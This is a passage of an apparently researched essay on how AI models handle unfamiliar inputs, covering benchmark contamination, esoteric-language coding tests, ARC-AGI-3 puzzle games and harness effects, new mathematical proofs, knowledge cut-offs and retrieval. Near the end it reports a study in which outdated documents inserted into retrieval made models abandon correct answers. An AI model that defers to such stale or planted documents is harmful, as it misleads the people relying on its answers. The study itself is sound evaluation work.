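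CLIP's lead over a standard network on Polish road signs could mean that it handles unfamiliar images better, or that the signs were already familiar, since its training pictures from the web may well have included Polish streets. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants to sell cars in Poland, but it matters a great deal for a new sign that nobody has photographed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to control what the model is trained on.

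### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

Language models have the same problem more severely. Their developers rarely publish the training text, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen the question in training. The leaking of test questions into training data is called contamination. Sharma and Chopra (2026) review some of the evidence for it in *EsoLang-Bench*. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared scores on a popular set of school mathematics problems with scores on newly written problems of the same kind, and found gaps of up to 8% for some models. Vipul Gupta and colleagues (2024) changed only the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test, which cut accuracy by up to 13%. These results concern older models, and the second reflects reliance on surface patterns more than leaked questions.

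Contamination and distribution shift need different remedies. A leaked question makes a test unreliable even as a measure of in-distribution generalisation. Replacing it with a fresh question of the same kind fixes that problem, but the new question may still be entirely familiar in style and content. Some benchmarks therefore use only problems published after a model's training data end. However, as Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, nobody outside the company that trained the model can see the training data, so they cannot measure how far such a problem lies from it.

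Voigt and colleagues avoided this by using a set of formulas small enough to list completely, with about 7 million distinct members. Each formula has one variable, x, and at most six operations, which can be of nine kinds, including addition, division, sine and square root. A model receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a formula that fits them all, so a single wrong output counts as failure. For example, if the pairs include (1, 0.84), (2, 1.82) and (3, 0.42), a correct formula could be x · sin(x).

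The researchers placed every formula on two maps. The map of behaviour puts formulas close together if their graphs have similar shapes, while the map of structure does so if their operations are arranged similarly, whatever they compute. The researchers could then measure the distance from any test formula to the nearest training formula.

Their first experiment changed only the proportions of the different kinds of formula, and every kind could occur in both training and the test. They drew one training set of a million formulas evenly across the map of structure and another evenly across the map of behaviour. A third, "diverse" set gave equal weight to every distinct behaviour and included the different ways of writing it. The table shows the share of test problems that a model solved on the first attempt.

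| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even across structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Even across behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The model trained evenly across behaviours has by far the best score on its own kind of test but solves only about 10% of the others. The diverse model solves about 19% on every test. A developer who looked only at in-distribution scores would pick the behaviour model, just as the hospital in the earlier example would pick the classifier that relies on staining. Diverse training nearly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar proportions but lowered the score on the behaviour test by about 12 points.

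In the second experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models only on formulas near the centre of a map and tested them on the outermost fifth. When the outer formulas had new behaviours, the models solved 13.1% both inside and outside the training region. When the outer formulas had new structures, the success rate fell from 18.8% inside the region to 13.0% outside it. The paper reports this as a drop of over 30%, which is a relative figure, so the models kept about 70% of their success rate on new structures.

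Part of that drop may occur because formulas at the edge of the structural map are harder to find, not because they are unfamiliar. Measuring how hard they are would require a model trained on some of them. Voigt and colleagues also found that the unfamiliar problems the models solved lay closer to the training set than those they failed. They take this as a sign that the models interpolate between remembered examples, but the same pattern would appear if distant formulas were more complicated. All the shifts in this study are mild by the standards of an open world, because the outer formulas use the same nine operations as the inner ones.

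Larger models did better on every test, but the gains were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same number of points. If each tenfold increase added 4 points, going from 19% to 31% would take a thousandfold increase. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures did not close as the models grew, and if anything it widened.

### Rare programming languages

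To test the largest models on unfamiliar material, Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short programming problems and asked five models to solve them in ordinary languages and in five obscure ones. The problems had four levels of difficulty, from printing a greeting to classic algorithms. Two of the models solved all 80 in Python. In the obscure languages, the best result was 11.2%, and several results were zero.

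The five languages are more like puzzles than practical tools. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat other commands. Befunge-98 programs run in four directions across a grid. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda programs contain only functions applied to other functions, and Shakespeare programs are written as the script of a play. The code-hosting site GitHub lists 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

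Adding two numbers illustrates the difficulty the models faced. Python can do it in one short line, but Brainfuck reads and prints character codes rather than numbers. If the input is "5 7", a program that adds the first two characters it reads gets 53 for the "5" and 32 for the space, and prints the character with code 85, a capital U. A correct program has to find where each number ends, convert it digit by digit, add, and convert the sum back, all while moving through memory one cell at a time.

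Each model received full documentation of the language. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 points, which is within the range of chance. With eight independent attempts instead of one, GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that did best overall, improved from 5.0% to 8.8% on Befunge-98. It reached 11.2% when it was shown its program's output and allowed to repair the program up to five times. No model solved any problem above the easiest level. An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that in-context learning mainly activates what a model has already learned in training.

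One objection is that these languages are hard by design, so a low score need not reflect unfamiliarity. Sharma and Chopra agree that the languages are deliberately exotic, but reply that difficulty alone does not normally reduce such models to single-digit scores. AI systems had by then won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made progress on open problems, and models also do well in less common but practical languages such as Rust. One of the researchers had also written solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, the program that runs the code. They report no scores for human programmers, however, and concede that proving their explanation would require an invented language of equal complexity, with the experimenter controlling how much the model trains on it.

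The reply shows that models can do difficult work in familiar notation. It does not separate the effect of rarity from that of awkwardness, because all five languages are both. The scores also don't follow rarity closely. Models scored higher in Befunge-98 (86 GitHub projects) than in Brainfuck (2,028), and higher in Shakespeare (11) than in Whitespace (125).

The other objection, which turned out to be the stronger one, is that making a few attempts at a finished program is not how people work in an unfamiliar programming language. A person would try out fragments, see what they do and build up a collection of parts that work.

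### Agents with an interpreter

Three months after the first results, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems. Each agent is a model plus its harness, the software that lets it edit files, run programs and keep its work from one problem to the next. Each agent could run code without limit and had three chances to submit a solution to hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table also gives each agent's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real Python projects.

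| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
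| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The 0 to 11% range therefore no longer describes what the best systems can do, and even these agents date from early 2026. Both studies tested GPT-5.4, so the difference came from its working conditions, not from a better model.

Instead of writing Brainfuck directly, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that print Brainfuck programs. The researchers call this metaprogramming, and nobody had told the agents to do it. In Python, an agent can name a memory cell, and it can write the procedure for adding two numbers once and reuse it in every later problem. To add two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test.

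GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with documentation alone and 5 with five rounds of repair. It solved 29 as an agent that had to write the Brainfuck itself, and 79 when it was free to use a generator. It did about as well with generators in JavaScript or Rust as with ones in Python.

When Sharma and colleagues described the strategy in words to three weaker agents, the agents' Brainfuck scores hardly changed. When they instead supplied working helper code that contained no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Extra runs of the interpreter likewise helped the agents that could already use them, while the weakest still scored near the bottom.

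These results also weaken the early conclusion about in-context learning. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so anything they learned about Brainfuck during a session was in their input and their files. They learned almost nothing from three worked examples, but the best of them learned enough by running many small experiments. Examples can also help when the new language resembles a known one. Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Michael Wang and colleagues (2025) in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

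The table shows that choosing a system by its score on familiar work is risky. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 are 1.4 points apart on SWE-Bench Verified but 88 points apart on the rare languages. Across the six agents, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so the familiar score accounts for roughly half of the variation in the unfamiliar one, compared with nearly all of it for the ImageNet models. Six agents are too few to fit a line with any confidence. They also ran in three different harnesses, which could have affected their scores, though two of the agents did about as well when the researchers moved them to another harness.

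What this success shows about handling novelty depends on what made it possible. Brainfuck's rules are short and complete, and have been public since 1993. The interpreter immediately and correctly shows the result of every experiment, and a failed experiment does no harm. Under these conditions, an agent can make an unfamiliar problem familiar by trial and error. A self-driving car that encounters a police officer waving traffic through a red light has no complete set of rules for the situation and cannot try several responses to see which one avoids a collision.

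### What small models can show about large ones

Voigt and colleagues' models had two to eight layers and trained for at most a day on a single processor. They had to write the answer directly, without intermediate reasoning or a chance to check it. The researchers acknowledge these limits, but suggest that log-linear gains reveal a fundamental bottleneck in this kind of network, and that large models' impressive coding scores may often come from interpolation within an enormous training set.

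Experiments on small models are good for finding out which properties of training data matter, because only they let an experimenter change one property and hold the rest fixed. One such finding, the advantage of diverse data, agrees with what Fang and colleagues found using far larger collections of images, and the two studies together are more convincing than either alone. The contrast between new behaviours and new structures is also a reasonable hypothesis about large models. The best coding agents seem to exploit it, since they express a new task in familiar Python structures and let a program handle the unfamiliar structure.

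A curve fitted to small models that answer directly can't predict how much an interpreter will change the size of the gap for a large model. On Brainfuck, adding an interpreter raised the number of problems solved from 5 to 79. Voigt and colleagues recommend combining networks with search and checking candidate programs, which is close to what the agents do.

*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from much less evidence. It claims that large language models, because of how they work, cannot extrapolate beyond their training distribution. The researchers asked a model to produce measurements from an unusual electrical circuit and compared these with real ones. The model's values for voltage, current and resistance were far too consistent, agreeing with one another to about sixteen decimal places, whereas small independent errors meant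 that the real values never quite agreed. Giving the model the full experimental procedure did not help.

The experiment is a good reason not to accept invented measurements as evidence. But the model had no circuit to measure, and a physicist inventing the same readings would also get the noise wrong. A result from one circuit cannot support a claim about every task outside the training data. The coding agents also fit that claim poorly, because once they could run experiments and see the results, they succeeded in languages almost absent from public code.

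## Models that work out the rules of a new environment

The coding agents that learned Brainfuck were given its complete rules. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that ARC Prize announced on 25 March 2026, does not tell players the rules or the goal. The best AI model scored 0.5% at launch. By September, a model had scored 99.9% on hidden games, learning each one as it played, with no change to its weights. This is the strongest evidence so far that a trained network can handle an environment whose rules it has not seen before.

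### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or, in some games, undoes the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with an action. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one. Later levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles (*Schema*, 2026).

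*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on the benchmark, describes how the foundation tried to make the games both new and fair. The games rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The developers also checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

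Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Across all the candidate games, 486 people made 2,893 attempts, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

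A player who solves a level by trial and error earns little, because the score depends on the number of actions:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the agent took)²

The baseline comes from people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game. If five people did, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions among them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit. The foundation stops an agent when it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, at which point completing the level would be worth 4% of the credit.

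Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. Many people would score no higher. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using the foundation's records, that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

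The foundation held a preview competition in 2025, before the launch. The winning entry scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. It tried those actions to look for a winning combination. An agent has to work out the rules to score much higher.

### How a fixed network learns a game

Suppose a new game is played with five keys and shows a blue square, a closed gate and a yellow ring. The agent guesses that four of the keys move the square in the four directions and that the fifth does something else. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign these effects to the keys. The agent presses the first key and the square moves right, which leaves 24 possibilities. Three more presses reduce them to 6, then 2, then 1.

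The weights have not changed, but the network's input now includes the four key presses and the resulting pictures, so it can choose the right key for moving up. This is in-context learning, but unlike GPT-3, which could use only the worked examples someone supplied in its prompt, this agent produces its own examples and can press whichever key has the most uncertain effect.

A single picture has 4,096 cells, so a long game soon fills the space available for the input. An agent can keep what it has learned by writing notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent that tests its guesses with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can reread after the pictures have dropped out of its input. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games. The agent scored 75.56%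 on the competition's public leaderboard, running on one graphics processor with no internet access.

A record of moves does not include the reasons for them. If the agent moves the square onto the yellow ring to test whether this opens the gate, and the gate stays closed, the record shows only that the square moved. The agent may make the same guess again ten moves later if its harness deletes its reasoning after every move. Keeping the reasoning leaves the failed guess and the plan it belonged to in the agent's input.

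The agent can also write the rules as a program that takes a picture and an action and returns the next picture, as the agent in *Schema* does. It then runs the program on every move it has made. If 39 of 40 predictions are correct, the remaining one shows which rule is wrong or missing. Once all the predictions match what happened, the agent can use the program to look for a winning sequence of moves. Only moves in the real game count towards the score, so it can test a thousand plans in the program and play the best one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model did something similar, representing the games' mechanics as logical rules and developing its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

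*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument for why such a loop of acting and checking can succeed where a network alone cannot. Adjusting a model's weights can add only information found in the data used to adjust them, whereas a system that consults outside sources can also handle cases that depend on information from those sources. The researchers call their formal version of this result tautological, but it does explain what happens in ARC-AGI-3, where a system can learn what the first key does by pressing it but not by training on the opening picture, however long the training.

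### The scores and the harness dispute

The launch scores gave little hint of what was coming. GPT-5.4, which had solved nearly all the problems in rare programming languages when it worked as a coding agent, scored 0.2%. In May, the foundation analysed 160 runs by two newer models that were also below 1%, and identified three systematic errors in their reasoning, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. Scores on the hidden games then rose quickly:

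| Model | Month (2026) | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the first and last scores as 7.78% and 100.00%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results that the foundation released on 4 December, compares the two harnesses for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

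GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because the harness determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use at each move. OpenAI had found the same problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again before each move from a record of moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about 42 pictures even at one character per cell.

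OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised overlong conversations instead of cutting off their beginnings. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. The harness had an even clearer effect on GPT-6 Astra. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the harness that preserved its earlier work. At maximum effort in the standard harness, it scored 34 points lower.

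Constantin rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models ran in different harnesses. In the same harness, the score still rose eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The foundation's more serious reason to distrust harnesses was that they can contain a human designer's understanding of the games. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses with access to three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The standard harness is therefore the fairer way to compare models from different companies. However, retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about any game, and few people would deploy an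 agent that forgot its reasoning after every move, so the higher score is better evidence of whether a system can learn new rules.

NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a general-purpose agent system that adds persistent memory, tools and a supervisor that can intervene when progress stalls, and reports a rise from a 30% baseline to 100%. However, the 100% comes from the 25 public games, which are easier and which anyone can study. The baseline matches the 30.16% that ARC Prize lists for Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize's official leaderboard excludes public games. NVIDIA is therefore probably comparing a score on easier games with one on harder games, and its result is weaker evidence about performance in new environments than GPT-6 Astra's score on hidden games.

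The harness results may also partly reflect a lack of robustness. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that deletes it makes them work in conditions unlike those in training. Some of the lost points must come from the missing information, which would handicap a person too. Others may come from the unfamiliar set-up, but the published scores do not separate the two causes.

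### What the scores refute

These results contradict some of the pessimism about trained networks. Kimuya and colleagues claimed that large language models cannot extrapolate, which already fitted the coding agents poorly and is now even harder to defend. The ARC Prize Foundation was more careful, but in April *ARC-AGI-3* described the latest models as having "limited ability to cover novel domains". Less than five months later, a model had mastered the foundation's collection of novel domains.

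The scores do not settle the other claim, that training does not aim at robustness to novelty, because they do not show where the skill came from. There is a good case that training covered this skill. Developers use reinforcement learning on many tasks in which a model acts, receives the result and corrects itself. Finding a fault in an unfamiliar program by running it is fairly similar to finding out what a key does by pressing it. For a network with enough of this training, a hidden game may be another example of a familiar kind of task, much as a new photograph of a stop sign is for the road-sign network. Meta-learning is supposed to work this way too.

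Developers could even train a model on imitations of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method for the earlier ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that connects them. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, very little in the real test is new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' exact number-to-colour code, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. For ARC-AGI-3, Frieder submitted one version of the competition agent with weights adjusted by reinforcement learning. We cannot tell from the scores alone how much training of this kind the commercial models have had.

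The opposing argument is that the human testers were not beginners either. They had spent years handling objects and using screens with buttons, and the games' designers deliberately relied on their experience with objects. Nobody can learn a game without some expectations about how games or objects behave, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. If a network has learned from its training to form guesses, test them with little effort and keep track of the results, and does this well in games it has never been shown, it is hard to say what else a learner should be able to do.

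This second case is convincing up to a point. Lehman and colleagues' ideal agent, which only recognises tasks from its training, would do badly in games with new mechanics. GPT-6 Astra must therefore be doing more than recognising tasks, unless its training included close copies of the hidden games. But a skill learned through practice can still fail when a new situation lacks something that all the practice had in common. Whether the skill amounts to robustness to novelty depends on how much the practice environments and the games have in common that is missing from the wider world.

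A model can do well on related tests without being good at working out the rules of a new environment. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. Different harnesses may explain part of that gap, but the table does not list which ones were used.

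### How the games differ from an open world

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same throughout, so an agent that has confirmed what a key does can note the rule and rely on it for the rest of the game. Such notes would become misleading in the chess match imagined by Samothrakis and colleagues, where the rook suddenly starts moving like a bishop. An agent that keeps the rules as a program has some protection, because the first strange rook move would contradict the program's prediction. ARC-AGI-3 games don't test whether the agent would then doubt the rule or look for another explanation.

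An agent can also recover from mistakes in ARC-AGI-3. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player can restart a level at any time, and that the restart counts as one action. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent tries something rash, loses after 6 actions, restarts and then completes the level in 20 more. It has used 27 actions, so it still scores (20/27)², or about 55%. The forager who tries the deadly mushroom learns just as much about the rules but cannot restart. Exploring by trial and error works well in the first situation and is dangerous in the second, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that an agent can tell which one it is in.

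Nothing on the grid changes while the agent thinks, and neither reasoning nor running code counts towards the score. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, presumably much of it for reasoning between moves. A car approaching a flooded road, by contrast, has a few seconds to react while the water and the other traffic keep moving.

The agent is also told that it is playing a game, so it has a reason to explore, and the foundation has made sure that people can win. In the SAIL-ON experiments, by contrast, the novelty was introduced without warning. Similarly, a self-driving car may come upon a police officer directing traffic, and it has no reason to explore until it detects that the usual rules no longer apply.

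The 25 public games let developers learn the format, but this practice is a smaller problem than it might appear. The foundation released software that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, so it ignores scores on these games and deliberately made the hidden ones different. There is still a slight risk that the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models will leak, because they have to pass through the companies' servers. Developers can also practise on real-world situations, but they can't choose which new ones to reserve for testing.

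### New proofs under rules that never change

Recent results in mathematics are also hard for the pessimists to explain, and leaked test questions cannot account for them. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and connections. It says that every network has a set of loops that together include each connection exactly twice, as long as removing any single connection would not split the network. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces include each edge exactly twice. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Faisal mentions this proof together with one by OpenAI on the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe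 how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it.

These proofs were new, so no training data contained them. A model can therefore produce correct work that goes beyond everything in its training data, at least when it can search for a long time and check its steps. Some of the steps may resemble ones in older proofs, and one could call the result interpolation in a very abstract space, as Lehman and colleagues do with much of what people achieve in language. But calling it interpolation is not much of a criticism if interpolation in this sense is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

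The problems lay outside the training data, but P(y | x), here the relation between a proposed proof and the verdict "valid" or "invalid", stayed fixed. A step that follows from the axioms will still follow from them next year, whoever uses it. A failed attempt uses computing time but does no other damage. Fixed rules and harmless failures also make ARC-AGI-3 unlike an open world. Mathematics is easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because the problem and the rules are stated in advance.

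Ability in mathematics did not carry over directly to the games, either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. When its reasoning was retained, it scored 38.3% on the public games, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol's successor scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, alongside the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal recounts that the foundation's organisers think the proofs and the games draw on a common set of abilities: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration.

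The proofs weaken one argument about unlisted events. Kay and King observed that nobody could have given a probability to the invention of the wheel without already having the idea. A proof of an old conjecture may need an idea that nobody has described before, so a system that finds such a proof is not limited to choosing from a list that its designers wrote. But the new idea in a proof answers a question that somebody has already stated exactly, whereas a car can meet a forty-first road sign before anyone has stated the problem. The organisers credit AI with working through open problems "once they are formalised", in Faisal's summary, and they plan to aim their next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, at tasks that require genuinely new ideas.

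## Worlds that change with time or react to the model

The rules of mathematics and of ARC-AGI-3's games do not change over time or from one model to another. Few practical tasks are this stable, because facts go out of date and people change their behaviour once they know how a system will respond. A network can therefore become less accurate in use even though its weights and its score on the original test stay the same.

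### Knowledge cut-offs

A language model's training text ends at some date, called its knowledge cut-off. A model with a cut-off in December 2023 was trained on nothing about later elections, court rulings or software releases. People may keep using it for years, and their questions gradually become less like its training text.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what this costs. They trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of news. One model's articles stopped in September 2017, while the other's included some from 2018 and 2019. Both models then had to predict the words of the same unseen articles from 2018 and 2019. The measure was perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss:

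perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model with a perplexity of 20 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. On one news collection, the outdated model had a perplexity of 21.3, 16% higher than the up-to-date model's 18.4. The difference was 8% on scientific abstracts and 6% on a second news collection, and in all three collections it was larger for later test articles. The size of the difference depends partly on how much of the up-to-date model's training text came from the test period, which was about a third for the first news collection and 6% for the second.

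A larger model did not solve the problem. Adding 60% more weights lowered perplexity by 5.5%, but as the test articles became more recent, perplexity rose as fast as it did for the smaller model. On articles from late 2019, the smaller up-to-date model did better than the larger outdated one. Both had fewer than half a billion weights, so these results provide little evidence about how much a model hundreds of times larger would gain.

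Newer experiments show that the effect depends heavily on the subject. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, used 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion weights from scratch on data ending at seven dates about two years apart, and compared the older models with the newest. The table shows how much higher the older models' perplexity was, on average, on material from after their training data ended.

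| Material | Extra perplexity on later material |
|---|---|
| Documentation of PyTorch, a software library released in 2016 | 22% |
| Web pages in general | 18% |
| Answers on a programming site | 16% |
| News sites | 11% |
| Wikipedia pages | 7% |
| Documentation of NumPy, a much older library | 2% |
| Answers on a mathematics site | −2% |

The older models had also trained on less text in total, so age does not account for the whole difference. But that disadvantage applied to every row, and the mathematics answers were no worse. A ten-year-old explanation of how to integrate a function is as good as a new one, but the right command in a young software library may change with the next release.

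*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* adds a direction to this picture. Its researchers trained a separate model on each year's web text and tested every model on every year. They measured:

excess loss = loss of the model trained on year s, tested on year t − loss of the model trained and tested on year t

Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year, and it was higher when the test year came later. A likely reason is that text can discuss events from earlier years but not from later ones. People can only use a model after training it, so they face the higher loss. Some of the drift comes from the way the archive is collected. In 2017, Common Crawl began to include pages linked to the million most popular websites, and the number of distinct sites in the three collections doubled or tripled.

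A model that gets worse at predicting text does not always get worse at answering questions. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* also tested two GPT-5.6 models on dated questions. Their accuracy rose over the years on questions about news articles and fell on a task that involved predicting scientific citations. *Test of Time* (2025) found that models did no worse on papers published after their cut-off when a language model had written the questions from those papers. Accuracy did decline after the cut-off when the task was to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts. The paper's explanation is that rewriting makes the source unrecognisable, so having read it no longer helps. If this is right, the cut-off mainly limits a model's memory of particular texts, and its problem-solving skill carries over to later material.

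Recent test questions are more useful than older ones for choosing a model. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, last year's score predicted this year's with about a third less error than the average of all previous years did. This approach still relies on next year being much like the last.

### What search and retrieval repair

A model can make up for missing knowledge if the facts are in its input. The outdated model in Lazaridou and colleagues' study had great trouble with words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. Its perplexity was 695 when such a word first appeared in an article and 76 the second time, provided the first appearance was still in the text the model could use. In another test, the researchers supplied a news article with each question, and a model whose training text ended in 2008 answered questions about 2009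 exactly as well as one whose training text ran to the end of 2009.

Retrieval software automatically searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the question, so the model can report yesterday's election result without any change to its weights. This corrects many of the errors caused by a training cut-off. The remaining errors arise when the system doesn't search or when it finds an outdated document.

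A system that searches only when the model's confidence is low will miss many outdated facts, because models often give them with high confidence. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,511 questions, such as who coaches a football club or governs a state. It measured how often each method scores a fact that has changed since the cut-off higher than one that has not, so guessing gets 0.5. Methods based on the model's uncertainty, consistency or apparent truthfulness got between 0.49 and 0.56. A simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity got between 0.80 and 0.93.

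The model's internal activity cannot reflect events after training, but it presumably reflects how likely a fact was to change, for instance because a coach had already stayed longer than most. When only 20% of answers could be checked, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a rule based on how often such facts change and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. The classifier was trained on changes that had already happened, so it predicts routine turnover well but may predict unprecedented changes poorly.

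Outdated documents are a harder problem. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice, law, software or company policy had been reversed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a genuine document from before the reversal. Without instructions to trust the document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When told to follow it, the models got 66% and 75% wrong. In a stress test with outdated documents, the more recent GPT-5.5 abandoned its correct answers to 74 of 83 medical questions.

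Models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, which shows they can use retrieved text, but they have trouble judging whether it still applies. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same document containing old advice, with the question dated either before or after that advice was reversed. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the input also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the two large models switched to the new answer in at least 47 of 50 cases.

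A search system could supply that information, but somebody first has to record that the advice has lapsed. Favouring recent documents reduced the errors by 5 to 10 percentage points where the dates were accurate. Models can still make mistakes after the new document is found. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave two small Qwen models a correction together with the obsolete fact it replaced, and the models sometimes used the obsolete fact. *RAG or Learning?* (2026), which tested models on real events from 2024 and 2025, similarly found that existing methods have difficulty staying consistent as facts keep changing.

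All of these cases concern facts that somebody has written down, but a driver who reaches a bridge a minute after it collapses will find no document that mentions the collapse.

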